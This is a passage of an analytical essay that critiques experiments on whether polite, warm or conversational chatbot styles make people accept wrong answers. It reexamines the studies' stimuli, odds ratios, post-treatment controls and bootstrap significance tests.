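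### The Hearst Castle answers

Pak and colleagues print all four versions of the chatbot's answer to one question, "Who designed Hearst Castle?" The right answer is the architect Julia Morgan, but the false versions credit an invented Italian immigrant, Giancarlo Fabbroni. The criticisms that follow are an interpretation of these four texts, not points that Pak and colleagues make. The texts for the other 29 questions may be better or worse.

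The polite versions are hardly warm, since they contain no greeting, compliment or offer of help. In a single prompt, the researchers asked a chatbot to add two politeness markers to each neutral text and to make it less conversational and more like an encyclopaedia entry. Both rewrites use "with respect" and are otherwise stiff. In everyday English the phrase often introduces a disagreement, and it is strange in a statement about who designed a building. A student might have slowed down because the prose was odd, whether or not it seemed courteous.

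A more serious problem is that the polite false answer hints that it may be wrong. It ends by saying that new light on Fabbroni's role "warrants polite further inquiry", which a reader could easily take as a sign that the story is unsettled. The neutral false answer ends by mentioning drawings that sold for millions, and neither version of the true answer suggests that anything needs further inquiry. If many of the polite false answers contained similar expressions of doubt and the true ones did not, students could have caught more errors by responding to the doubt, even if the politeness itself had no effect. That would raise sensitivity, as the experiment found.

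The paper's appendix shows how such a mismatch could arise. The chatbot's first polite draft of the true answer also ended with an invitation to ask more questions. When the researchers asked for a shorter text, the chatbot dropped the invitation. They then asked which politeness markers it had used, and it listed "with respect" and the deleted invitation. Their check therefore credited the true answer with a marker that students never saw, while the false answer kept a similar phrase.

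The polite rewrites may also have sounded more doubtful in general, because the chatbot treated tentative wording as polite. When the researchers asked Claude to explain politeness markers before using it for the rewrites, its list included hedging language and words such as "may" and "could" that make a request more tentative. These words are polite in a request, but in a factual answer they suggest lower confidence. If the hedges were spread evenly over true and false answers, students would be more cautious about both, but if they were mainly in the false answers, they would help students tell the two apart.

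Some evidence suggests that this kind of wording matters. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment on AI-written explanations, people noticed fewer errors when the explanations sounded confident, although their trust and agreement did not change significantly. Hedged explanations did little better than neutral ones (detection rates of 50.4% and 47.0%, with widely overlapping margins of error). But the experiment changed the tone of sound and faulty explanations in the same way, and a hedge that appears only in false answers is a better clue to which answers are wrong.

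The rewrites changed other things too. The neutral false answer opens by stating that Fabbroni designed the castle. The polite one begins with "Records show" and says that Hearst commissioned him to work in secret, but never plainly calls him the designer. The added claim that he worked out of the public eye makes an unlikely story sound even less likely. The polite true answer still states directly that Morgan designed the castle.

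The polite versions were also longer on average, by about 8 words when the answer was true (73.8 against 66.0) and about 10 when it was false (75.3 against 65.0). The extra words took less than a second to appear, so reading time alone probably explains little. Their content is more important. The Hearst Castle answers are not typical in length, since both polite versions are shorter than the neutral ones. The true answer went from about 95 words to 63.

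A cleaner rewrite would leave the factual text untouched and add the same courteous phrase, in the same place, to true and false answers alike. The neutral version could have a filler of equal length. For instance:

| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | In brief, Julia Morgan designed Hearst Castle. | In brief, Giancarlo Fabbroni designed Hearst Castle. |
| Polite | If I may, Julia Morgan designed Hearst Castle. | If I may, Giancarlo Fabbroni designed Hearst Castle. |

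Even "if I may" might sound slightly unsure, and it is one word longer than "in brief". Before the experiment, people who don't know which answers are true should therefore rate how polite and how confident each text sounds. The researchers could then drop any phrase that changed the confidence rating. After the experiment, the students should say how polite the chatbot seemed.

Part of the question might be answerable without a new experiment. If Pak and colleagues still have the 30 polite false answers, independent readers could mark the ones that hint at doubt. Hedging would be the likelier cause if the polite group's advantage came mostly from those questions, while an equal advantage on the other questions would favour politeness. The comparison would be imprecise, because each student saw nine wrong answers spread at random over 30 questions, so only about 16 students saw each polite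 false answer. A new experiment could give a firmer answer by adding a version of the assistant that expresses doubt without courtesy.

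## A warm search chatbot whose errors were accepted more often

Pak and colleagues tested answers that were polite but hardly friendly. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested a much warmer chatbot that used praise, emojis and offers of help, and got the opposite result. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, and the researchers conclude that warmth increases overreliance. However, agreement with right answers rose almost as much, so participants may simply have become more willing to agree. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the analysis adjusts for opinions that the warm tone could have changed.

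The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and analysed the answers of 199 people aged 19 to 78. Each person answered six factual questions with four options each. The chatbot's answer appeared on the page, and participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on the other three, in a random pattern. Each participant had either the warm or the neutral chatbot throughout.

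Participants in this study could look things up, whereas Pak and colleagues' students had only the chatbot to rely on. A button below the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also message the chatbot, visit other websites or ask another AI tool. This is closer to how people use chatbots at home. A browser extension logged the pages participants opened, so measuring verification didn't depend on their memory of what they had checked.

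### "Amazing question!"

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1. Yazan and colleagues generated a right and a wrong answer to each question in a neutral style. The warm chatbot then rewrote both, and the researchers edited the results to have the same structure. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", continued with emotional words and emojis, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further.

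The greeting and the closing offer were the same for right and wrong answers, so they gave no clue to which was which. This avoids the main problem with the Hearst Castle answers. However, a model rewrote the middle of each answer, and an enthusiastic rewrite may also sound more confident. Participants rated how warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic the answers were, but not how confident they sounded, so some of the effect could come from more confident wording.

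The follow-up conversation was less controlled. Participants messaged the chatbot on just over a fifth of the questions, and GPT-4.1 replied live, with access to web search. A live reply could repeat the prewritten answer or contradict it, and the paper doesn't report how often each happened. If the warm chatbot repeated wrong answers more often than the neutral one, the two groups received different advice as well as different tones.

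Participants did find the warm chatbot warmer, rating it 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78 (p < 0.0001), a difference of nearly 0.8 standard deviations. The neutral rating is above the scale's midpoint of 4, and Yazan and colleagues take this to mean that people find chatbots fairly warm by default. The experiment therefore compared a very warm chatbot with a mildly warm one, and using a colder chatbot for comparison might have produced a larger effect.

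### What the odds ratios mean

Yazan and colleagues analysed the answers with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. It expresses an effect as a change in log-odds:

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the probability of agreeing with the chatbot. Someone who agrees 75% of the time agrees three times for every disagreement, so their odds of agreeing are 3. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the number by which warmth multiplies the odds. The odds ratios and intervals below follow from the published coefficients and standard errors.

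| Outcome | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Standard error | p | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 0.72 | 0.33 | .030 | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.92 |
| Agreed with a right answer | 0.66 | 0.35 | .057 | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.84 |
| Agreed, all answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | .077 | 1.60 | 0.94 to 2.72 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.30 | .347 | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.35 |
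| Answered correctly, all questions | 0.18 | 0.15 | .225 | 1.20 | 0.89 to 1.61 |

An odds ratio of 2.05 means that the odds of accepting a wrong answer about doubled, not the probability. If someone accepts half of the wrong answers phrased neutrally, doubling the odds raises that to about 67%. The interval is also wide, so the true effect on wrong answers could be anywhere from close to nothing to nearly quadrupling the odds.

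The published models also allow an estimate for a typical participant, meaning someone with average scores on everything the researchers measured, whose first question came with a wrong answer:

| | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 75% | 85% |
| Accepts wrong advice (overreliance) | 35% | 53% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.15 | −0.56 |

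These figures apply to one typical person, and group averages would differ by less. Many participants agreed with the chatbot nearly always or hardly ever, and doubling their odds of agreeing would change their acceptance rates by only a few percentage points. Someone who accepts 95% of wrong answers would rise to 97.5%, and someone who accepts 5% to about 10%. With a rough allowance for variation between people and questions, the gap between the groups would be about 10 percentage points for wrong answers and 8 for right ones. Yazan and colleagues do not report the percentages for each tone.

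### A general readiness to agree

Yazan and colleagues say that participants agreed more with the warm chatbot "specifically when it provided incorrect information". They had predicted that warmth would make users agree more in general and so increase overreliance. They partially accept that hypothesis because only the effect on wrong answers was statistically significant. They consider this result more consequential than the one they predicted, since agreeing with a misleading chatbot can do harm.

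The evidence that wrong answers differ is a p-value of .030 compared with one of .057. As with Guyton's two stages of automation, this does not show that the two effects differ. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a blog post on statistics, gives a more extreme example in which two identical experiments have p-values of .005 and .2 but are still compatible with the same underlying effect, because the difference between two estimates is less certain than either estimate alone.

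In this experiment the two effects differ by 0.72 − 0.66 = 0.06. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.33² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.48

The difference is about an eighth of its standard error, so there is no sign that warmth affected wrong answers more than right ones. The usual way to test this is to fit one model to all the answers, with a term that lets the effect of warmth depend on whether the chatbot was right. Yazan and colleagues fitted a model to all the answers but report no such term.

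A more lenient criterion would produce equal effects on both kinds of answer. For the typical participant, d′ hardly changes and c falls by about 0.4. Acceptance rises by more percentage points for wrong advice (18) than for right advice (10), mainly because acceptance of right advice was already high and had less room to grow.

However, the evidence against a change in sensitivity is weak. The 95% interval for the change in d′ runs very roughly from −0.6 to +0.5, although it may be somewhat narrower because the same people gave both sets of answers. The interval includes an improvement as large as the one Pak and colleagues' polite chatbot seemed to bring, and a decline of the same size.

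Other results in the paper fit the same interpretation. Participants who trusted chatbots more agreed more with both right answers (0.54) and wrong ones (0.71). In the models that combine all the answers, people varied greatly in how readily they agreed with the chatbot, but the estimated variation in their overall accuracy was zero. That makes sense if people differed mainly in their criterion, because half the chatbot's answers were right, so the gains and losses from agreeing roughly cancelled out.

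Warmth did not clearly reduce accuracy either. Over all six questions, the estimated effect of warmth on accuracy was slightly positive. When the chatbot was wrong, the estimated drop in accuracy was much smaller than the rise in agreement, partly because, as in Pak and colleagues' quiz, participants who rejected a wrong answer could still answer incorrectly. The warm tone may have persuaded some participants to replace one wrong answer with another.

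### Conflicting sources

Yazan and colleagues attribute their result to uncertainty. They argue that when the chatbot was wrong, participants found that other sources contradicted it and had to choose which to believe. Earlier research by Kim and colleagues had suggested that uncertain people who already have an AI answer do not search further. Warmth would then make them more likely to accept the chatbot's answer. On this account, warmth has little effect when the chatbot is right and other sources confirm its answer.

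But the questions don't fit that contrast well. Yazan and colleagues took one question from a public collection of questions that chatbots had answered wrongly, and wrote the other five to be hard in the same way, with sources that conflict or match only part of the question. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer is bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study, but the answer on many web pages is Asian elephants, based on a better-known 2006 study. The researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer.

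A participant who received the right answer and looked it up could therefore easily run into pages about elephants, and one who received the wrong answer could just as easily find pages that supported it. If warmth matters most when sources disagree, it should affect acceptance of right and wrong answers alike on these questions, which is roughly what happened. The uncertainty explanation may be correct, but it gives little reason to expect an effect specific to wrong answers.

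Some of the "wrong" answers are also open to dispute. One question asks when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers accept 2009, for France, and count 2000, for Estonia, as wrong, though they concede that Estonia would be correct if the question asked which country first declared internet access a human right. They also note that a Wikipedia page supports the answer they count as wrong on plant diversity in South America. A careful person could check these answers and still agree with the chatbot, so agreement doesn't necessarily show blind acceptance. This doesn't bias the comparison between tones, since both groups had the same questions, but it makes the results a poorer guide to how users respond to plain falsehoods such as the coughing myth.

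### Controlling for opinions that the tone may have changed

The coefficients for warmth come from models that also control for other variables, which means that they compare participants with the same scores on those variables. The models of agreement include ten variables besides warmth. Random assignment fixed two of them, the order of the questions and whether the first answer was right. The researchers measured the other eight after participants had seen the chatbot's tone:

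- trust in chatbots and familiarity with AI terms, from questionnaires at the end
- confidence in the answer, familiarity with the topic, and how hard the question seemed for the chatbot, rated after each question
- messages sent to the chatbot, visits to other AI tools, and visits to ordinary websites

Controlling for such variables can distort the estimated effect of a randomised treatment. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, give an example from their own research. More than 1,100 people read a short biography of a judge in Colorado and said how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office. Half of them also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. The mention of Trump lowered support by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. After reading the biography, participants also placed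 the judge on a scale from liberal to conservative. When Montgomery and colleagues controlled for how far each person felt from her politically, the effect shrank to 0.06 points and was no longer significant. Among people who felt close to her, the mention of Trump appeared to raise support by 0.26 points.

The reversal is an artefact of controlling for how close people felt to the judge. Trump's interest made her seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than the people who felt close to her without it. Controlling for closeness therefore undid the balance that random assignment had created between the two groups. Montgomery and colleagues show that this kind of bias can go in either direction and be of any size, and that a larger sample does not remove it. The practice is common, and they found it in 35 of 75 experiments published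 in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014.

An invented case shows how it could affect a study of warmth. Suppose half the participants are sceptics, who accept 30% of wrong answers, half are believers, who accept 70%, and tone has no effect on what anyone accepts. With the neutral chatbot, all the sceptics report low trust and all the believers report high trust. The warm tone changes only some participants' questionnaire answers.

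| Wrong answers accepted | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot: half the sceptics now report high trust | Warm chatbot: half the believers now report low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reporting low trust | 30% | 30% | 43% |
| People reporting high trust | 70% | 57% | 70% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The bottom row correctly shows that tone made no difference. But comparing people with equal trust scores would suggest that warmth made them more careful in the middle column and less careful in the last column. Both reactions are plausible, since some participants in the real experiment wrote that the chatbot's enthusiasm had won them over, and others wrote that it had put them off.

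If warmth increases trust, and people who trust a chatbot agree with it more, controlling for trust removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. The true effect could then be larger than the published one.

The rating of how hard the question was for the chatbot is an even bigger problem. It is one of the strongest predictors of agreement in the paper, and Yazan and colleagues take this to mean that people reject answers to questions they think are beyond a chatbot. But participants gave the rating after choosing their own answer, and someone who has just rejected the chatbot's answer has an obvious reason to say the question was too hard for it. The rating may therefore be partly a result of the decision it is meant to explain.

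The warmth estimate may depend on how the controls enter the model. The effect on agreement with all answers (0.47) is smaller than the effects on agreement with right and wrong answers separately (0.66 and 0.72), although one would expect it to fall between them. This is probably because the combined model estimates a single effect for each control variable across right and wrong answers, while the separate models allow those effects to differ.

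Yazan and colleagues treat trust as a stable attitude, since their questionnaire asked about AI chatbots in general rather than the one in the experiment. That might be reasonable for people with years of chatbot experience. But participants filled in the questionnaire right after a chatbot had given them three wrong answers, which could well have shifted their general attitude.

Asking about trust first would also have had problems. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, point out that an early question can change how people respond to what follows. A participant who has just been asked whether chatbots are dependable might read the next chatbot answer more suspiciously. Blackwell and colleagues analyse a compromise that randomly assigns participants to get the questions before or after the treatment, but they show that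 this still leaves considerable uncertainty without further assumptions.

But Yazan and colleagues didn't need the trust scores to estimate the effect of warmth. Because the warm chatbot was assigned at random, they could compare how often each group agreed with its chatbot, perhaps adjusting for the question and the order. They could still publish that comparison from the data they have.

Another problem would remain, because they also excluded people after the experiment had begun. They collected data from 231 participants and removed 32. Some had failed more than three of the six checks on which option the chatbot had chosen, and others had given nearly identical ratings throughout without consulting anything. The most important rule removed people who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. Those people are the clearest cases of unchecked reliance,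 and if the warm tone produced more of them, removing them would make warmth look less influential than it was. They do not report how many of the 32 used each chatbot.

### Warmth and checking

A warm tone could also increase overreliance by making people less inclined to check the chatbot's answers. Yazan and colleagues tested this with three further regression models and found that warmth had no significant effect on visiting an ordinary website (coefficient −0.59, SE 0.88, p = .502), visiting another AI tool (0.24, SE 0.77, p = .751) or sending the chatbot a message (−0.72, SE 0.84, p = .388).

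Warmth did not predict verification, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. For ordinary websites, the 95% interval runs from a cut of about 90% in a participant's odds of checking to a tripling. The effect on the whole group would be much smaller than either extreme, because most participants had firm habits. Of the 199, 82 opened an ordinary website on every question and 63 never did. The models also control for trust, which strongly predicted fewer visits to websites. If warmth discouraged checking by making people trust the chatbot more, the estimates would leave out that part of its effect.

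The extension is an imperfect measure of checking. It recorded which pages people opened but not what they read there, and Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have avoided it by using a separate browser window. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed may be unusually relaxed about technology or unusually willing to follow instructions, and either trait could affect how they respond to a friendly chatbot. The researchers suggest a laboratory study with a fixed set of sources, which would be less realistic but would show exactly what each participant had seen.

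Checking other sources did not reliably help, either. Participants who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people were anchored to the chatbot's answer because they saw it first, and stopped checking when they found a page that agreed with it. A simpler explanation is that the researchers had picked wrong answers that were common in search results. Participants who used more AI tools did score higher, and the paper recommends consulting a second one. But individual participants were no more accurate on questions where they used more AI tools than usual, so people who use several tools may be more accurate for other reasons.

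### Whether people noticed the influence

Yazan and colleagues say several times that warmth "subconsciously" nudged people towards the chatbot's answer. Their main evidence is that only 7 of the 199 participants mentioned warmth when asked at the end how they had decided whether to trust or doubt the chatbot's answers.

Seven is a small number, but about half of the participants used the neutral chatbot, which had little warmth to mention. The question also asked for reasons, not for everything participants had noticed. They did notice the tone, since they rated the warm chatbot as warmer. They may have missed its influence on them, but nobody asked them about that.

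Whether participants mention an influence is a poor measure of whether they were aware of it. In the same written answers, 149 participants did not specifically mention trusting or distrusting chatbots, yet trust was among the best predictors of agreement. Yazan and colleagues do not conclude from this that trust works subconsciously.

The seven who did mention warmth disagreed about it. Four counted it against the chatbot, including one who noted that the chatbot was often wrong despite its cheerful manner. Three counted it in its favour, and one of them wrote that the chatbot's enthusiasm, along with the information behind its sources, had made them trust it. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that seven people are too few to explore such differences, and suggest that the effect of warmth may vary between people. If warmth attracts some users and repels others, the average effect in any experiment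 will depend partly on who takes part.

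## Friendly greetings when users cannot see the answer

Yazan and colleagues' participants could read the chatbot's answer and reject it if it looked wrong or another source contradicted it. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) showed players only the start of a reply, such as "I'm happy to help! I believe it's...", and had them decide whether to rely on the hidden answer. Friendly greetings made the agent seem much warmer but raised reliance by less than 2% on average. The paper's better-known 30% figure measures something else.

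### A trivia game with hidden answers

Each round showed a trivia question, such as the capital of Estonia, and the opening words of an AI agent's reply. The player could rely on the agent or say they would look up the answer later. Players who relied on the agent gained points if its hidden answer was right and lost points if it was wrong, while those who chose to look it up scored nothing. Players knew that the points did not affect their pay. They also didn't have to look anything up, so choosing that option was closer to stating an intention than to the checking that Yazan and colleagues logged.

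The replies were worded as confident ("I'm certain it's..."), moderately confident ("I believe it's...") or unsure ("It could be..."). *Relying on the Unreliable*, an earlier study by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, had collected these phrases from nine language models then in public use. People played the game between January and June 2024, so the phrases come from models that are now several generations old, and people with more experience of chatbots might respond to them differently.

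Zhou and colleagues left out plain replies ("The answer is...") because the earlier study had found that people nearly always rely on them. But models rarely say how confident they are unless prompted to, as Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) point out in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. The game therefore tested greetings on replies that ordinary users seldom see. Reliance on plain replies was already so high that a greeting could hardly have increased it.

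Hiding the answer avoids a problem in Pak and colleagues' quiz, where the polite rewrites changed some of the factual claims. The game can show whether a greeting makes people readier to rely on an agent, which is similar to a more lenient criterion, but not whether it makes them worse at detecting errors, because players had no answer to check. A greeting that raised reliance in the game might have no effect on a reader who sees the coughing advice and knows it is a hoax.

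### A much warmer agent and slightly more reliance

In the greeting experiment, 50 participants played with two agents that used the same confidence wording, but one opened half its replies with a friendly greeting. Zhou and colleagues tried several greetings, which on average raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33.21% and of its competence by 8.13%. Reliance rose by only 1.68% on average, with increases from 0.13% to 2.87% depending on the greeting.

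If these are percentage points, the average greeting led players to rely on the agent about one extra time in every 60 replies, with a range from about one in 770 for the least effective greeting to about one in 35 for the most effective. Reliance rose with every greeting, which suggests a real but very small effect. The warmth ratings serve as a manipulation check and indicate that players noticed the friendly tone, so a failure to notice it doesn't explain why the effect is small.

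An earlier version of the paper describes a similar experiment in more detail. Fifty participants each played with three agents, which answered the same 30 geography questions with the same mix of confidence wording. One was called Agent37821 and another Gordon. The third, Marvin, began a random half of its replies with "I'm happy to help!" The last column below is a rough calculation that assumes greetings came before half the confidence phrases of each strength.

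| How often players relied on the agent | Agent37821 | Gordon | Marvin, all replies | Marvin, with greeting | Marvin, without greeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | 86.4% | 88.0% | 89.2% | 91.0% | 87.4% |
| Moderately confident wording | 47.4% | 49.3% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 48.0% |
| Unsure wording | 6.4% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 6.6% |

The greeting had the most effect on moderately confident replies, where players had the most room to change their minds. Players relied on Marvin's replies with a greeting 8 points more often than on Gordon's equally confident replies, but relied on Marvin's other replies slightly less often than on Gordon's. Over all 30 replies, they relied on Marvin about 2.2 points more often than on Gordon, which is within the range Zhou and colleagues later found for different greetings.

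The greeting therefore seems to have affected how players treated the reply it came with, rather than their overall view of Marvin. Perhaps they took "I'm happy to help!" as a sign that Marvin knew the answer to that question, and its absence as a sign that Marvin was less sure. If so, greeting users in every reply might have less effect, because the greeting would no longer distinguish one reply from another. An experiment could test this by comparing an agent that always greets users with one that never does.

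Zhou and colleagues mark most of these differences as statistically significant, including the 1.6-point difference between Agent37821 and Gordon on confident wording, but their test probably overstates the evidence. They used the bootstrap, which draws repeated random samples from the data to see how much an average varies by chance. They drew 1,000 samples and appear to have counted each one as a separate observation, since a test they report in full has 1,998 degrees of freedom. This would inflate a difference, relative to its standard error, by a factor of about 32 (√1,000).

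If we roughly treat every decision in the game as independent, the 8-point gap between Marvin's replies with a greeting and Gordon's replies is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 3.4-point gap between all of Marvin's moderately confident replies and Gordon's is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the 1.6-point gap between the two agents that never greeted users is about half a standard error.

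### Where the 30% comes from

In the greeting experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025), adding a greeting raised reliance by 1.68%. The abstract of the published version, which covers nine studies with 450 participants, states that greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" cause people to see a model as more competent "and in turn, rely 30% more on their generations". A reader would naturally take the 30% to be the effect of adding a greeting.

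The 30% is the difference in reliance between players who thought an agent was more competent and players who thought it was less so. Zhou and colleagues assigned the greetings but not the players' opinions of competence, so this is a correlation, and it could arise even if greetings had no effect. Suppose every player ignores the greeting. Half of them believe in AI, rate every agent 4 out of 5 for competence and rely on 65% of its replies. The other half are sceptics, who rate every agent 2 and rely on 35%. Reliance would still differ by 30 points between the two groups.

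Players rated the agents after deciding whether to rely on them, so their decisions could also have influenced their ratings, as with the difficulty ratings in Yazan and colleagues' study.

Even if perceived competence did cause reliance, a greeting could not produce most of the 30%, because it changed perceived competence so little. In the earlier version of the experiment, the agents' competence ratings averaged about 3 out of 5. A rise of 8.13% from there is about 0.24 points. If the 30% is a difference of 30 percentage points, spread evenly over the four steps from the lowest rating to the highest, each step is worth 7.5 percentage points of reliance. The greeting would then add

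0.24 × 7.5 ≈ 1.8 percentage points

This is close to the 1.68% that Zhou and colleagues measured. The paper's two figures are therefore compatible, but only the smaller one is an estimate of the effect of a greeting.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.97 between perceived warmth and reliance. Reliance rose from 35% among players who gave the lowest warmth ratings to 64% among those who gave the highest. Correlations this strong are very rare in research on individual behaviour, but this one was calculated from averages for each level of the rating scale, which removes most of the differences between people who gave the same rating.

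The relationships are much weaker in an appendix regression that appears to use individual players' ratings. Perceived competence explained 33% of the variation in reliance, warmth 7% and humanlikeness 6%. If each figure comes from a separate model, the correlation with reliance is about 0.57 for competence (the square root of 0.33) and about 0.26 for warmth.

The three percentages add up to 46%, but a model with all three ratings and the player's identity explained only 34%, so the ratings must overlap. Beyond perceived competence, the other two ratings add at most one percentage point. On this evidence, players who found an agent warm relied on it more mainly because they also tended to find it competent.

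Some people rely on any agent more than others do, and that final model should have accounted for this by including each player's identity. But adding identity explained almost nothing, which is surprising because Yazan and colleagues' participants varied so much in their general readiness to agree. Zhou and colleagues may have entered identity in a way that did not capture each player's habits. Since every player tried more than one agent, a better test would check whether each player relied more on the agent they thought more competent.

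### The same phrase from a confident agent

Another Rel-A.I. experiment gives a reason to doubt that perceived competence simply raises reliance. Fifty participants played with two agents that answered the same 30 geography questions. Both agents used moderately confident phrases in 20 replies. In the other 10, one sounded certain and the other unsure.

| | Usually confident agent | Usually unsure agent |
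|---|---|---|
| Relied on confident wording | 95.2% | – |
| Relied on moderately confident wording | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Relied on unsure wording | – | 9.6% |
| Relied on all replies (calculated) | 66.7% | 41.5% |
| Competence rating (out of 5) | 3.35 | 2.45 |
| Willing to play with it again | 74% | 39.8% |

Players relied on the same moderately confident phrases less when they came from the usually confident agent. (The paper's text gives 49% and 54% instead of 52.4% and 57.4%, but the gap is 5 points either way.) Zhou and colleagues think people judge a phrase against the speaker's usual way of talking, so "I'm pretty sure it's..." sounds doubtful from an agent that is normally certain and confident from one that is normally unsure. They cite similar psycholinguistic findings on how listeners adapt to the way other people express uncertainty.

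When the wording was the same, players relied less on the agent they thought more competent. Over all 30 replies, they relied on it far more, because a third of its replies sounded certain. A correlation between competence ratings and total reliance can therefore mislead. Here it would be strong and positive, but the wording could explain all of it. Wording can't explain the 30% in the greeting experiment, where both agents used the same wording.

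The 5-point gap is less certain than the paper suggests. Zhou and colleagues report a t-statistic of about 62, but if they counted the 1,000 bootstrap samples as observations, the corrected value is 62.25 / √1,000, or about 2, which is borderline significant. They also report a 20% difference between the agents in reliance on "I'm pretty sure it's...". That is the largest difference among many phrases, and with only 50 players, each agent's rate for a single phrase could easily be off by 7 points or more.

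They add that the phrases players relied on least with the confident agent showed the largest increases in reliance with the unsure one (a correlation of −0.38). Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, because a phrase that happens to get an unusually low rate with one agent will probably get a higher rate with the other.

The subject of the question also affected reliance. In a further experiment, 50 participants played with five agents, each answering questions on a different subject. They relied on moderately confident replies 58.5% of the time in college mathematics and 59.8% in abstract algebra, compared with 52.7% in philosophy, 51.0% in world religion and 49.6% in law. These gaps of about 6 to 10 points are several times the average effect of a greeting. Participants in a pilot with a different set of subjects similarly relied more on replies in accounting and clinical knowledge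 than in law and trivia.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation, although a language model does not work like a calculator. The difference could also come from the game's alternative to relying on an agent, which was looking up the answer. A player can expect to find the meaning of a term in Jainism with a quick search, but looking up whether a particular polynomial meets a technical condition is much harder. Players may have relied on the mathematics agents because a search seemed less likely to work, even if they trusted those agents no more than the others.

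## A conversational health assistant that gives false information

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar showed people a complete but false answer from an AI health assistant, whereas the players in Zhou and colleagues' study saw a greeting but no answer. People trusted the assistant more when its style was more conversational. However, the experiment measured ratings rather than decisions, and it apparently included no true answers for comparison.

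The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent it one of a set of sample prompts, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an article from Penn State, where Sundar is a professor. Some of the false replies were absurd, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Participants then rated credibility. Liao and Sundar preregistered the study, recording their plans in advance. They combined two styles of assistant with four ways of checking its answers, making eight groups of about 60 people.

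According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help*, the conversational assistant made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, while the other version gave instant, impersonal replies. Digital Trends calls the first version warm, but only the small talk clearly conveys friendliness. Gradual typing may make the assistant seem more like a person, and remembering details could make it seem more competent. Since all of these changed together, the result can't show which of them mattered, and it is little help to a company deciding whether to drop the greetings from its chatbot.

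The abstract reports that the conversational style increased trust, but not by how much. The sample size gives a rough idea of how small the effect could be. With about 240 people per style, the two averages would differ significantly if they were at least

1.96 × √(1/240 + 1/240) ≈ 0.18

standard deviations apart. Psychologists would usually call a difference of that size small. The true effect may be much larger, but statistical significance alone doesn't show that it is.

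### Credibility ratings without true answers

Nobody in the experiment had to choose a treatment or decide whether to follow the advice. Rating a claim's credibility comes closer to measuring belief than rating the chatbot's trustworthiness, which partly measures how warm it seemed. But credibility ratings can rise without anyone accepting the claim. For example, if the ginger claim's average rating were 1.5 out of 7 with the impersonal assistant and 2.2 with the conversational one, nearly everyone in the second group might still think the claim is false.

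All the participants seem to have received false claims, since the design did not vary whether the information was true and the abstract describes the assistant only as one that spreads misinformation. Without true answers for comparison, higher ratings could reflect either a reduced ability to tell true claims from false ones (lower sensitivity) or a greater willingness to believe claims in general (a more lenient criterion). If only the criterion changed, the same style would also make people more likely to believe good advice, such as to call an ambulance for chest pain.

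### The same text as a chat, an article or a forum post

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which a total of 1,222 people rated short answers to general questions, such as what appendicitis is or how many people died on the Titanic. The answers included both accurate and faulty information. Some people watched a recording of ChatGPT typing the answers, some heard the voice assistant Alexa speak them, and others read them as a Wikipedia article. The content was the same in each format.

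Anderl and colleagues inserted errors into the answers on half the topics. A reader could catch some of these errors without knowing the subject. For example, one answer advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises to avoid being noticed.

In both experiments, people found the accurate answers more credible than the faulty ones, but the gap was smaller with Alexa than with Wikipedia. The evidence on ChatGPT is weaker, because the gap was significantly smaller than with Wikipedia in the second experiment (p = 0.029) but not in the first (p = 0.212). The abstract nevertheless states that people detected errors better in static text than with either conversational agent. Format also had only a small effect on the gap, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 2% in the second, after setting aside what the other factors explained.

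The video format, rather than conversation, may also explain the difference. Anderl and colleagues treat both kinds of text as easy to reread, but participants watched the chat as a video, so they may have had to pause or replay it to reread a sentence. That could make errors harder to catch even for someone who never thought of ChatGPT as a conversation partner. However, participants only watched someone else's exchange, and Anderl and colleagues expect the conversational effect to be stronger when people ask the questions themselves.

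When asked about the sources in general, participants rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy than chatbots or voice assistants, yet they found the same information more credible when a chatbot or voice assistant presented it. People who say they don't trust chatbots may therefore still believe what a chatbot tells them.

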